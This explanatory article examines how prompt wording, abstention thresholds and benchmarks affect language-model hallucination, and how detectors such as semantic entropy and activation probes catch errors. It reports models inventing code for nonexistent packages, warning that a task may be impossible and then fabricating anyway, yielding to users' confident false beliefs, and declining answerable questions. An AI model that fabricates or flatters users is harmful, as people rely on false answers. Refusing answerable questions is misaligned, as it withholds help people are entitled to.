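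In one request, the user wanted to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such answers are dangerous as well as useless, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

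Models were much better at noticing requests that looked wrong. They fabricated code for only 14% of misspelled package names, but for 94% of correctly spelled JavaScript packages that didn't exist. Larger models often recognised mathematical impossibilities, yet the five largest still fabricated code for 85% of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. A plausible name gives the model no sign that the package doesn't exist, and instructions don't supply the registry's contents. A program can check whether the package exists by looking up its name in the registry.

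In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Telling the model to stop after such a warning might prevent some of these errors, but it is less likely to help with the 66% of hallucinated responses in which the model expressed no doubt.

Sixteen of the 17 models ran at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and developers often lower it to make answers more reliable. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so if the most probable answer is a fabrication, the model will give it consistently. The results can't show how the same models would have done at a higher temperature, but they do show that a low temperature doesn't eliminate fabrication.

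### A confident user

A question can also be about a false claim, and the user's tone then affects whether the model rejects it. Le Jeune and colleagues presented conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and common misconceptions at three levels of confidence, with wordings such as "Could it be true that..." (low), "Many people seem to agree that..." (medium) and "I firmly believe that..." (high).

Ten of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, rejected false claims significantly less often when the user sounded confident. The largest drop was 15%. The three Claude models and the three Llama models showed no significant change, but the test used 227 tentative questions and about 350 confident ones per model, so it could have missed small effects.

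Dora suggests that training may be responsible. Developers use human ratings to make models helpful and agreeable, and a model that contradicts its user may get lower ratings. Some models resist the effect, so developers may be able to train it away. In the meantime, users can easily change "I firmly believe that X" to "Is X true?", but people who are sure of something false have little reason to do so.

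*Tone Matters* (2026) tested three small models that answer questions about images, using prompts about content that wasn't in the image, worded at five levels of forcefulness. The hallucination rate didn't rise steadily as the wording became more forceful. The paper suggests that very forceful wording can trigger refusals, which would lower the rate without making the model better at reading the image.

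### Demands for brevity

Developers often tell models to be brief because short answers are quicker and cheaper. Le Jeune and colleagues tested how this instruction affects answers to questions with false premises. They compared neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with concise ones, such as "Answer the question briefly", using several versions of each so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. Each model answered about 430 questions under the neutral prompts and 446 under the concise ones.

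Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse under the concise prompts, and the largest drop was 20%. The eleven included all three Claude models, which the user's tone had not significantly affected, so a model can be robust to one change in wording but not to another.

Dora's explanation is that a correction takes more words than an answer. A model can go along with the question about elite units by naming a country, but to correct it, the model has to explain that the plan came from a satirical article. Dasu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Their median refusal was 2,953 characters long, about a third longer than the median fabrication given without any warning.

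The effect may be different for questions without a false premise. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones. One reason could be that longer answers contain more claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while an answer with three claims has a 14% chance. Cutting answers from ten claims to three would lower the share with a hallucination by 26 points without making any single claim more reliable.

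Brevity instructions also shorten some models' answers more than others'. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gave large and small models the same instructions, such as to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and one sentence of explanation. The large models' answers became 60% shorter, falling from a median of 197 tokens to 78, while the small models' became only 15% shorter. A small model may therefore seem to tolerate brevity instructions because it mostly doesn't follow them.

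Developers who need short answers could still ask for corrections, with an instruction such as "Answer briefly, but point out any false assumption in the question first." The Phare results give a reason to test this, but they don't show how well it would work.

### Requests that sound routine

Dasu and colleagues also examined whether the social setting of a coding request affects the outcome. They wrapped their 270 impossible requests in ten different frames, of which these are five:

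| Frame | Requests | Hallucination rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% (52–76%) |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 63% (51–75%) |
| A user on a deadline | 24 | 52% (42–62%) |
| A quick, casual question | 30 | 44% (33–54%) |
| A user who is learning the language | 32 | 43% (32–53%) |

Models fabricated more often under the documentation frame than under the two frames with the lowest rates, which present the task as a question from a person. The difference was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models fabricate more when a task sounds like routine work that someone has already approved. Social pressure made less difference, as the rates for the deadline frame and for a frame in which a tech lead had asked for the code both fell in the middle.

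The size of this effect is uncertain because each request appeared in only one frame. Some of the gap between the documentation frame and the question frames could therefore come from differences in how hard the requests were. Dasu and colleagues assigned the frames more or less at random and found the same order of frames after adjusting for the type of request, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A better test would put every request into every frame.

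The other reason is that the comparison is between the highest of the ten frames' rates and the two lowest. Even if framing had no effect, ten rates with this much uncertainty would typically spread over about 17 points by chance, and the observed spread is 21. A rough test of whether the ten rates differ at all, based on the published intervals, gives a result almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

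The direction of the effect is still plausible. It resembles Le Jeune and colleagues' finding about tone, since a user's confident tone and a routine work order both imply that the matter is settled. But 21 points is probably an overestimate, and a programmer can't rely on the word "question" to prevent a fabricated package.

### Why the effects differ so much

The table below compares four changes in wording. The third comes from *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, which tested models released before 2025, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so its results are of historical interest. In its tests, the hallucination rate was highest with vague prompts and much lower with chain-of-thought prompts.

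| Change | Before | After | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation prompt, clinical cases with an invented detail (Omar and colleagues) | 65% | 7.7% | −57 | −88% |
| Combined prompt, misleading questions (Chen and Wang) | 27.6% | 22.4% | −5 | −19% |
| Chain-of-thought instead of vague prompts, older models (*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*) | 38.3% | 18.1% | −20 | −53% |
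| Documentation frame instead of question frames, impossible code (Dasu and colleagues) | 44% | 64% | +21 | +47% |

The starting rate of fabrication limits how far a prompt can lower it. In the test by Chen and Wang, the starting rate was only 27.6%, so no prompt could have produced a 57-point drop. The relative changes account for this, but they still differ widely.

High starting rates are common in tests made up entirely of traps. Suppose only 1 in 100 real clinical cases contains a false detail. A prompt that reduces the model's adoption of such details from 65% to 7.67% would then prevent about 0.6 errors per 100 cases. If it also made the model wrongly question a genuine detail in 1% of the other cases, it would cause about 1 new error per 100. The prompt's value would then depend on how serious each kind of error is. Omar and colleagues' result is most relevant where false details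 are common or a single one could do serious harm.

The model matters too. In a test with no supporting text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time when an instruction told them to do so, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 62% of the time, as *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports. An instruction that works well on one model may therefore do much less on another. But in the code study, the particular request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. (The request here includes its subject as well as its wording.)

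Remedies can also help with one kind of error and not another. *PRISM* (2026) tested three common strategies against several kinds of hallucination, and none improved results consistently across all the kinds. Adding or removing worked examples in the prompt made little difference, probably because examples show a model what an answer should look like without supplying the facts it needs.

A prompt may also lower the rate of fabrication by making the model answer less often. Researchers can check for this by including matched tasks that the model should complete. Dasu and colleagues wrote 91 of these by making small changes to their impossible requests, such as replacing a nonexistent package with a real one. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 such requests. The same tasks could be used to test whether an instruction to reject impossible requests also makes models reject possible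 ones.

Many published percentages leave out the information needed for such comparisons. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) repeats a claim that tagged prompts, which embed labels in the supplied text, had a "remarkable success rate of 98.88%" in eliminating fabricated information. It gives this figure without saying how often the models fabricated information before the tags were added, or how many correct answers were lost afterward. The tags would have prevented about two errors per hundred answers if the models had originally fabricated something in 2% of them, but about 79 if they had done so in 80%.

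An accurate percentage can still be ambiguous. Chen and Wang report a 5.12% reduction in hallucinations, which is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. The number of hallucinated responses fell from 124 to 101, a relative reduction of 19%. Someone promoting the prompt could truthfully cite the larger figure, and readers would need the counts to see that both figures describe the same result.

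## Telling a model it may decline to answer

Developers write most instructions against fabrication to improve a model's answers, but permission to abstain only gives the model an alternative to answering. It can replace a wrong answer with no answer, but it can't supply a right one, because it adds no facts about the question. The HACK study found that any rewording of a prompt can change whether an individual answer is right, but permission to abstain has no special effect of this kind.

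Telling a model it may decline can also make it decline questions it would have answered correctly. This is called over-abstention, and it is the main drawback of this kind of prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a test in which the instruction that stopped GPT-4o's hallucinations also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered.

### Coverage and error

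A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors, but the price in right answers rises as coverage falls. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and its confidence (its estimate of the chance that its answer is right) is accurate:

- On 40 questions its confidence is 95%, so 38 of its answers are right and 2 are wrong.
- On 20 questions its confidence is 80%, which gives 16 right and 4 wrong.
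- On 20 questions its confidence is 60%, which gives 12 right and 8 wrong.
- On 20 questions its confidence is 10%, which gives 2 right and 18 wrong.

The table shows what happens if the model declines every question below a given level of confidence.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 66 | 14 | 18% |
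| 75% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Declining the 20 nearly hopeless questions removes 18 errors and only 2 right answers. Raising the minimum confidence for answering from 75% to 90% removes 4 more errors, but also 16 right answers. Better calibration wouldn't prevent this loss, because the model's confidence in this example is already accurate. Four out of five answers given with 80% confidence are right, and the model can't identify which ones are wrong.

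On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions, compared with 99% for the older o4-mini, yet its accuracy over all questions was only two points lower. The share of its answers that were wrong was 54%, compared with 76% for o4-mini, a smaller drop than in the share of all questions answered wrongly.

### The confidence threshold

An instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" doesn't specify how unsure the model should be before it declines to answer. A 40% chance of being right may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cut-off in the prompt. Their instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is a number between 0 and 1, and then gives the scoring: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

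That penalty makes t the break-even point. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, the average score for answering is

> c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −ct leaves c > t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with 80% confidence gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With 70% confidence it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. Under this penalty, the four rows of the table above would score −28, 24, 36 and 32, so the 75% cut-off does best. (The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

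Conversely, a penalty of k points implies a threshold of k/(1 + k). Plain accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. A penalty of 1 point implies a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 points implies 90%.

Kalai and colleagues intend the rule mainly for benchmarks. They point to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, such as India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT, where candidates learn the rules in advance. A single model can be the best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer does best under a harsh penalty and one that rarely declines does best under a mild penalty, so the ranking depends partly on a penalty that the prompt didn't state.

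"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that the penalty for an error should ideally match the harm it causes, which varies too much between users and tasks for a benchmark to capture. This is less of a problem for a developer writing a prompt for one application, who has some idea of how much harm a mistake would do there.

### Whether models adjust to the number

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate and the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check for it using only the model's responses, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting the right and wrong answers at each.

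Four leading models did badly on a test of this kind in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for each wrong answer, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right with the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% with the 9-point penalty. The models may still have become more cautious as the penalty rose.

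*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a different pattern in Gemma 27B, a smaller model from Google. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence in its answers, then let it abstain, first without a threshold and later with one. In the first case, Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6% confidence. By the formula above, that cut-off would suit a user for whom a wrong answer does only 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Few people who worry about fabrication would choose that cut-off, which is a reason to state a threshold rather than rely on the default.

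Gemma's abstentions did change with the stated threshold, but not one for one. Raising the threshold by 10 points raised the confidence Gemma needed before it would answer by about 15 points, because each extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. The paper describes this behaviour as moderately conservative, and in practice it leads to some over-abstention.

The two results are compatible. The Gemma study compared abstentions with calibrated confidence scores, so it tested whether the model acts on its confidence. The SimpleQA experiment counted only final answers, so a model could fail either by not acting on its confidence or by being overconfident. A model that applies a 75% threshold to inflated confidence will still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. A developer who has measured the model's overconfidence on similar questions could ask for a higher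 threshold than the task needs. Without that measurement, the threshold in the prompt doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

Testing the effect of the threshold also requires keeping the rest of the prompt constant. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this with a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a given threshold, and otherwise to reply "IDK". Every prompt includes the same two worked examples, one asking for the capital of France (answered "Paris") and one asking which integer an unspecified person privately chose yesterday (answered "IDK"). Only the threshold and the final question change, so the researchers can attribute differences in abstention on the same question to the threshold. Both examples are extreme cases, though, so they give the model little help in deciding what to do with an answer that has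 a 60% chance of being right.

### Questions that have no answer

For some questions, abstaining is the correct response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing such questions. Some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information, assume something false, depend on opinion or concern facts that may be out of date. A model can't solve these problems by learning more facts, and larger models did little better than smaller ones.

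Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train reasoning models on. This is probably because the training rewards correct final answers to answerable problems, so a model gains nothing from learning to recognise unanswerable ones. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it didn't fix the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

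*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the reasoning models it examined often failed to abstain from unsolvable problems, even though they internally represented whether a problem was solvable. This is a relatively hopeful case for prompting, because the model already has the information it needs to decline.

Success on questions that leave out necessary information may not carry over to questions about obscure facts. If a question asks for someone's age without identifying the person, the omission is clear from the question itself. But a question about a little-known person's birthday looks just like one about Einstein's, and whether the model should decline depends on what its weights contain.

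### Obscure questions that do have answers

AA-Omniscience tests this second ability. All its questions have short, definite answers, but many are very obscure. One is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case. The answer is Faulkner County, and a model that replies "Polk County" has fabricated a plausible alternative.

Jackson and colleagues' 2025 prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A wrong answer loses 1 point, which implies a 50% confidence threshold for answering, but the prompt doesn't give the model that threshold.

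Grading also leaves some room for hedging. In one example from Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as "not attempted" even though Ginet is correct. Under the same rule, the model would have avoided a penalty if both names had been wrong.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed 600 questions that it had already published and others that had become too easy to show differences between models. It also added new questions and corrected some existing ones. None of the listed changes are to the prompt. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

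The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released in September, got 67.2% of the questions in the older version right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions (72.6% of the remaining 32.8%).

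The next table does the same for other models. All figures for Fable come from its maximum effort setting, and those for Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from its high setting.

| Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 9% |
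| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% | About 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | At most about two thirds | 4% | At most about 4% | At least about a third |

The last two rows are calculated from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so its wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions. The three highest net scores belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64. Argon's net score can't be above that, and since it gave so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't be much above 64% either.

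Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions right per hundred than Fable 5, and 1.8 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the two models score the same. With any larger penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5 would score higher, even though Fable 5.1 knows slightly more or guesses slightly better.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on the penalty in the same way. Suppose Argon got half of the questions right, in which case its wrong answers would come to 2% of the total. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, Fable would score 79 − 12k and Argon 50 − 2k. They would tie at a penalty of 2.9 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of about 74%. Fable would be the better choice if the penalty were lower, and Argon if it were higher.

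Models have improved quickly on this benchmark, but mostly not by abstaining more. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models tested, at 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. By August 2026, Fable 5 had scored 43 on the same version of the test. Of the roughly 38 points gained, 29 came from more right answers and about 9 from fewer wrong ones.

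### What the gaps between models imply

Artificial Analysis gives all the models it compares the same prompt, so the wording can't explain why the hallucination rate is about 57% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Argon. The difference must come from the models or their settings, most likely from training. Part of the gap may also come from how the rate is calculated. It covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which were 21% of the test for Fable and at least a third for Argon, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

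Two versions of one model make a cleaner comparison. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy on the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues was nearly equal, at 56% and 55%. If the rate fell from the 88% recorded for Gemini 3 Pro at launch to 50%, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 22%.

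The newer version must have become much better at declining the questions it would have answered wrong, though it may also have learned some new facts that hid part of the loss in accuracy. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined questions at random until it had removed the same number of errors, it would have lost more than 20 points of accuracy instead of one. The prompt already allowed the older version to decline, but it mostly guessed.

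Developers can also train a model to decline when it is uncertain. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a method for models that answer from supplied documents. Its objective favours correct answers and appropriate abstentions, and discourages wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions, so a model can't do well by declining everything. It estimates confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of 0.8. The prompt still tells the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and the training is meant to make it do so at the right times.

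These results don't show that prompting has little effect on current models. Every model received the same prompt, which permitted abstaining, so the comparison can't show how much that permission contributed or how a model would respond to different wording. Fable might approach Argon's error rate if the prompt set a threshold of 90%, and Argon might answer many more questions if the prompt encouraged guessing.

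Running both models at several stated thresholds would help settle this. If Fable made as few errors as Argon when answering the same share of questions, the gap would come from a difference in default caution, which a developer could change with a sentence in the prompt. If Fable still made more errors, it would be worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on these questions, and a stricter threshold would mostly make it withhold more of both.

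## What makes an error detectable

Prompting can make errors rarer, but some remain, and the harm they do depends partly on whether they are caught before a reader relies on them. Whether an error is detectable depends on both the error and the detector. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a program that compared the answers could show that at least two were wrong. Comparing answers would not expose the error if a model recommended the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite every time, but looking it up in the package registry would.

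Detectability is separate from the error rate. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and a detector catches 90% of those errors, 2% of all answers are undetected errors. If another model gets only 5% wrong but its detector catches half of those errors, 2.5% are.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a model gives ten answers, four of them wrong, and a detector scores each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspect answers:

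| Answers | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Right | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 |

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The example has four wrong answers and six right ones, which gives 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than all six right ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.20 scores higher than one. The detector therefore ranks 18 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%.

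To use the scores, a developer has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms:

| Flag scores of at least | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |

When errors are rarer, a flag is less likely to mark a real one, even if AUROC stays the same. In 1,000 answers with 400 errors, the 0.55 threshold would flag 300 of the errors and 100 correct answers. With only 40 errors, it would flag 30 of them and 160 correct answers. This problem gets worse as models improve. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a 90% confidence threshold sent 37 of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Spanish exam questions for review, and only three of them were wrong.

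A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the actual error rates, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are wrong. Halving every score in the example wouldn't change their order, so the AUROC would stay at 75%, but the average score would fall from 0.48 to 0.24, well below the actual error rate of 40%. In the rheumatology study, the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 81% even though its confidence was far too high. A developer with labelled examples can correct poor calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't improve their order.

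### Token probabilities

One of the easiest signals to compute is the probability that the model gave each token in its answer. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number. For an answer of n tokens, it is 1 divided by the nth root of the product of their probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a perplexity of 1.26. If the middle token were a guess with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 2.51.

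This method needs access to the probabilities but no extra model runs. However, it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Even if every likely answer gives the year 1889, the model may divide its probability between "In 1889" and "It opened in 1889". The method also misses false statements to which the model assigns high probability. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found almost no difference between the average token probabilities of hallucinated and grounded responses, and AUROCs of only 51–54% on two test sets.

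### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. SelfCheckGPT (2023) compares the main answer with the extra ones. One version uses a separate language model trained to recognise when two sentences contradict each other. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot, but each extra answer requires another model run.

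Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. A program groups answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates p_c, the share of answers in each group c.
4. It adds up the groups' contributions to the entropy:

> H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday ten times and answers 3 March five times, 12 June three times and 9 October twice. The entropy of the dates is then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. Ten different dates would give H = ln 10 = 2.30. If all ten answers gave the same date, H would be 0, even if their wording varied.

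EigenScore measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in their activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. Each answer's activations define a point in a space with many dimensions. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, which measure how far the points spread in different directions. Answers with similar activations lie close together and get a low score. The method needs both repeated answers and access to the model's internals.

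### Errors that the model repeats

A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten of Llama 3 8B's attempts were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. These hallucinations have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a correct answer that the model always gives.

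Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. They then tested detectors on four open models and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
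| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Semantic entropy mostly did worse than guessing at detecting the self-consistent errors. These errors have little or no entropy by definition, so correct answers that vary even slightly look more suspect than the errors do.

The problem may also grow as models improve. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across repeated answers were much rarer in the larger models. Self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

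A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added another model's activations to the classifier. Adding activations from Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 82.5% to 87.9% for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions.

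Comparing the reasoning behind a model's answers can also reveal disagreement when the answers themselves match. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the headquarters of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of a model's four answers were New York, which was wrong, but the reasoning behind them named different companies. A detector that compared only the answers would have found them mostly consistent.

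Letting a model abstain may leave the errors that are hardest to detect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that two open models had answered wrongly. They call an error a confabulation if no rewording corrected it and the model never expressed doubt about it. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of these confabulations.

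Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The model now expressed doubt on most of these questions, so its answers no longer counted as confabulations. The detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between detectors. Both times, the detectors were run only on the original questions, without the instruction, so the instruction didn't make any individual error harder to detect. Instead, it isolated the errors that the model still stated confidently when allowed to decline, and these were harder to detect on average.

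### Internal activations

The classifiers in Tan and colleagues' experiment are called probes. To build one, researchers collect answers from a model, label each as right or wrong, and record the activations at one stage of the model's calculations. They then fit a formula that gives each activation a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of error. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a well-known example.

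A probe adds little computation to each answer, but training it requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples of errors. Theory suggests that the labels are hard to do without. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detection can be reliable if the detector learns from labelled examples of both correct and incorrect statements. If it learns only from correct ones, detection is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from examples, which is impossible for most collections of possible languages.

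Probes often miss errors that differ from their training examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. It scored 80% on new HaluBench questions but 52% on another benchmark, RAGTruth. A developer therefore needs labelled errors from the task the probe will be used on, not just from a public benchmark.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to detect errors is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot and doesn't require generating extra answers, but it misses errors that the model states confidently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of 98 out of 100. GPT-5.6 got 97% of the questions right, and Gemini got 84%.

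Stated confidence is also a poor detector if it hardly varies. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence was much better than guessing, with an AUROC of 81%. Its average confidence was 89%, compared with 95–99% for the others. Asking Gemini whether its answer was true, instead of asking for a number, reduced its AUROC to 51%.

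ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by squared error. A model that gives an answer 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% confidence loses 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than that, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse. This score combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence estimates, so it can't be converted into an AUROC.

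### Outside sources

Checking a claim against an outside source can catch even an error that a model repeats with complete confidence. A program identifies the claim, finds a source that covers it, and compares the two. The check can fail if the source is wrong or the program misreads it. It can also fail because the source doesn't cover the claim, since few sources are as complete as a package registry. In document-grounded tasks, the source is the supplied document, and a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) often makes the comparison.

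Finding an error is also easier than correcting it. Kim and colleagues found that methods that added outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, and other methods corrected almost none. They suggest that the added information often doesn't include the fact the model lacks.

### Why published scores are often too high

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have decided this with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. One common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. But suppose the reference is "1889" and the model answers "The Eiffel Tower first opened to the public in 1889". Only one of the answer's ten words matches, so this correct answer scores 0.18 and counts as a hallucination.

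ROUGE labels favour detectors that respond to length. *The Illusion of Progress* compared them with a judge model's labels, which matched human judgements much more closely in a check of 200 answers. For Mistral 7B's answers to one question set, perplexity had an AUROC of 85% with the ROUGE labels and 58% with the judge's. This is a drop of 27 percentage points, or 31% of the original score, but the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Semantic entropy was more stable, falling from 78% to 71% on average for Mistral and rising by about a point for Llama 3.1 8B.

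The average length of a model's repeated answers was a fairly good detector of errors. Even with the judge's labels, it had AUROCs of 72% for Llama and 71% for Mistral when the prompt included examples, compared with 77% and 73% for semantic entropy. A new detector should therefore have to outperform answer length before researchers credit it with finding falsehoods.

Abstentions can also inflate detectors' evaluation scores. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to responses that openly expressed doubt. Flagging "I don't know" can therefore raise a detector's evaluation score, even though a reader would notice that response anyway.

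A third problem is that some benchmarks put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found this in four of the six collections they examined. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 98% without using anything from the model. One of their own probes scored 96% there but only 62% when the model wrote its answers freely. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports 98.4% on HaluEval, which is weak evidence that its method can detect hallucinations unless its tests ruled out this shortcut.

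### Comparisons under common conditions

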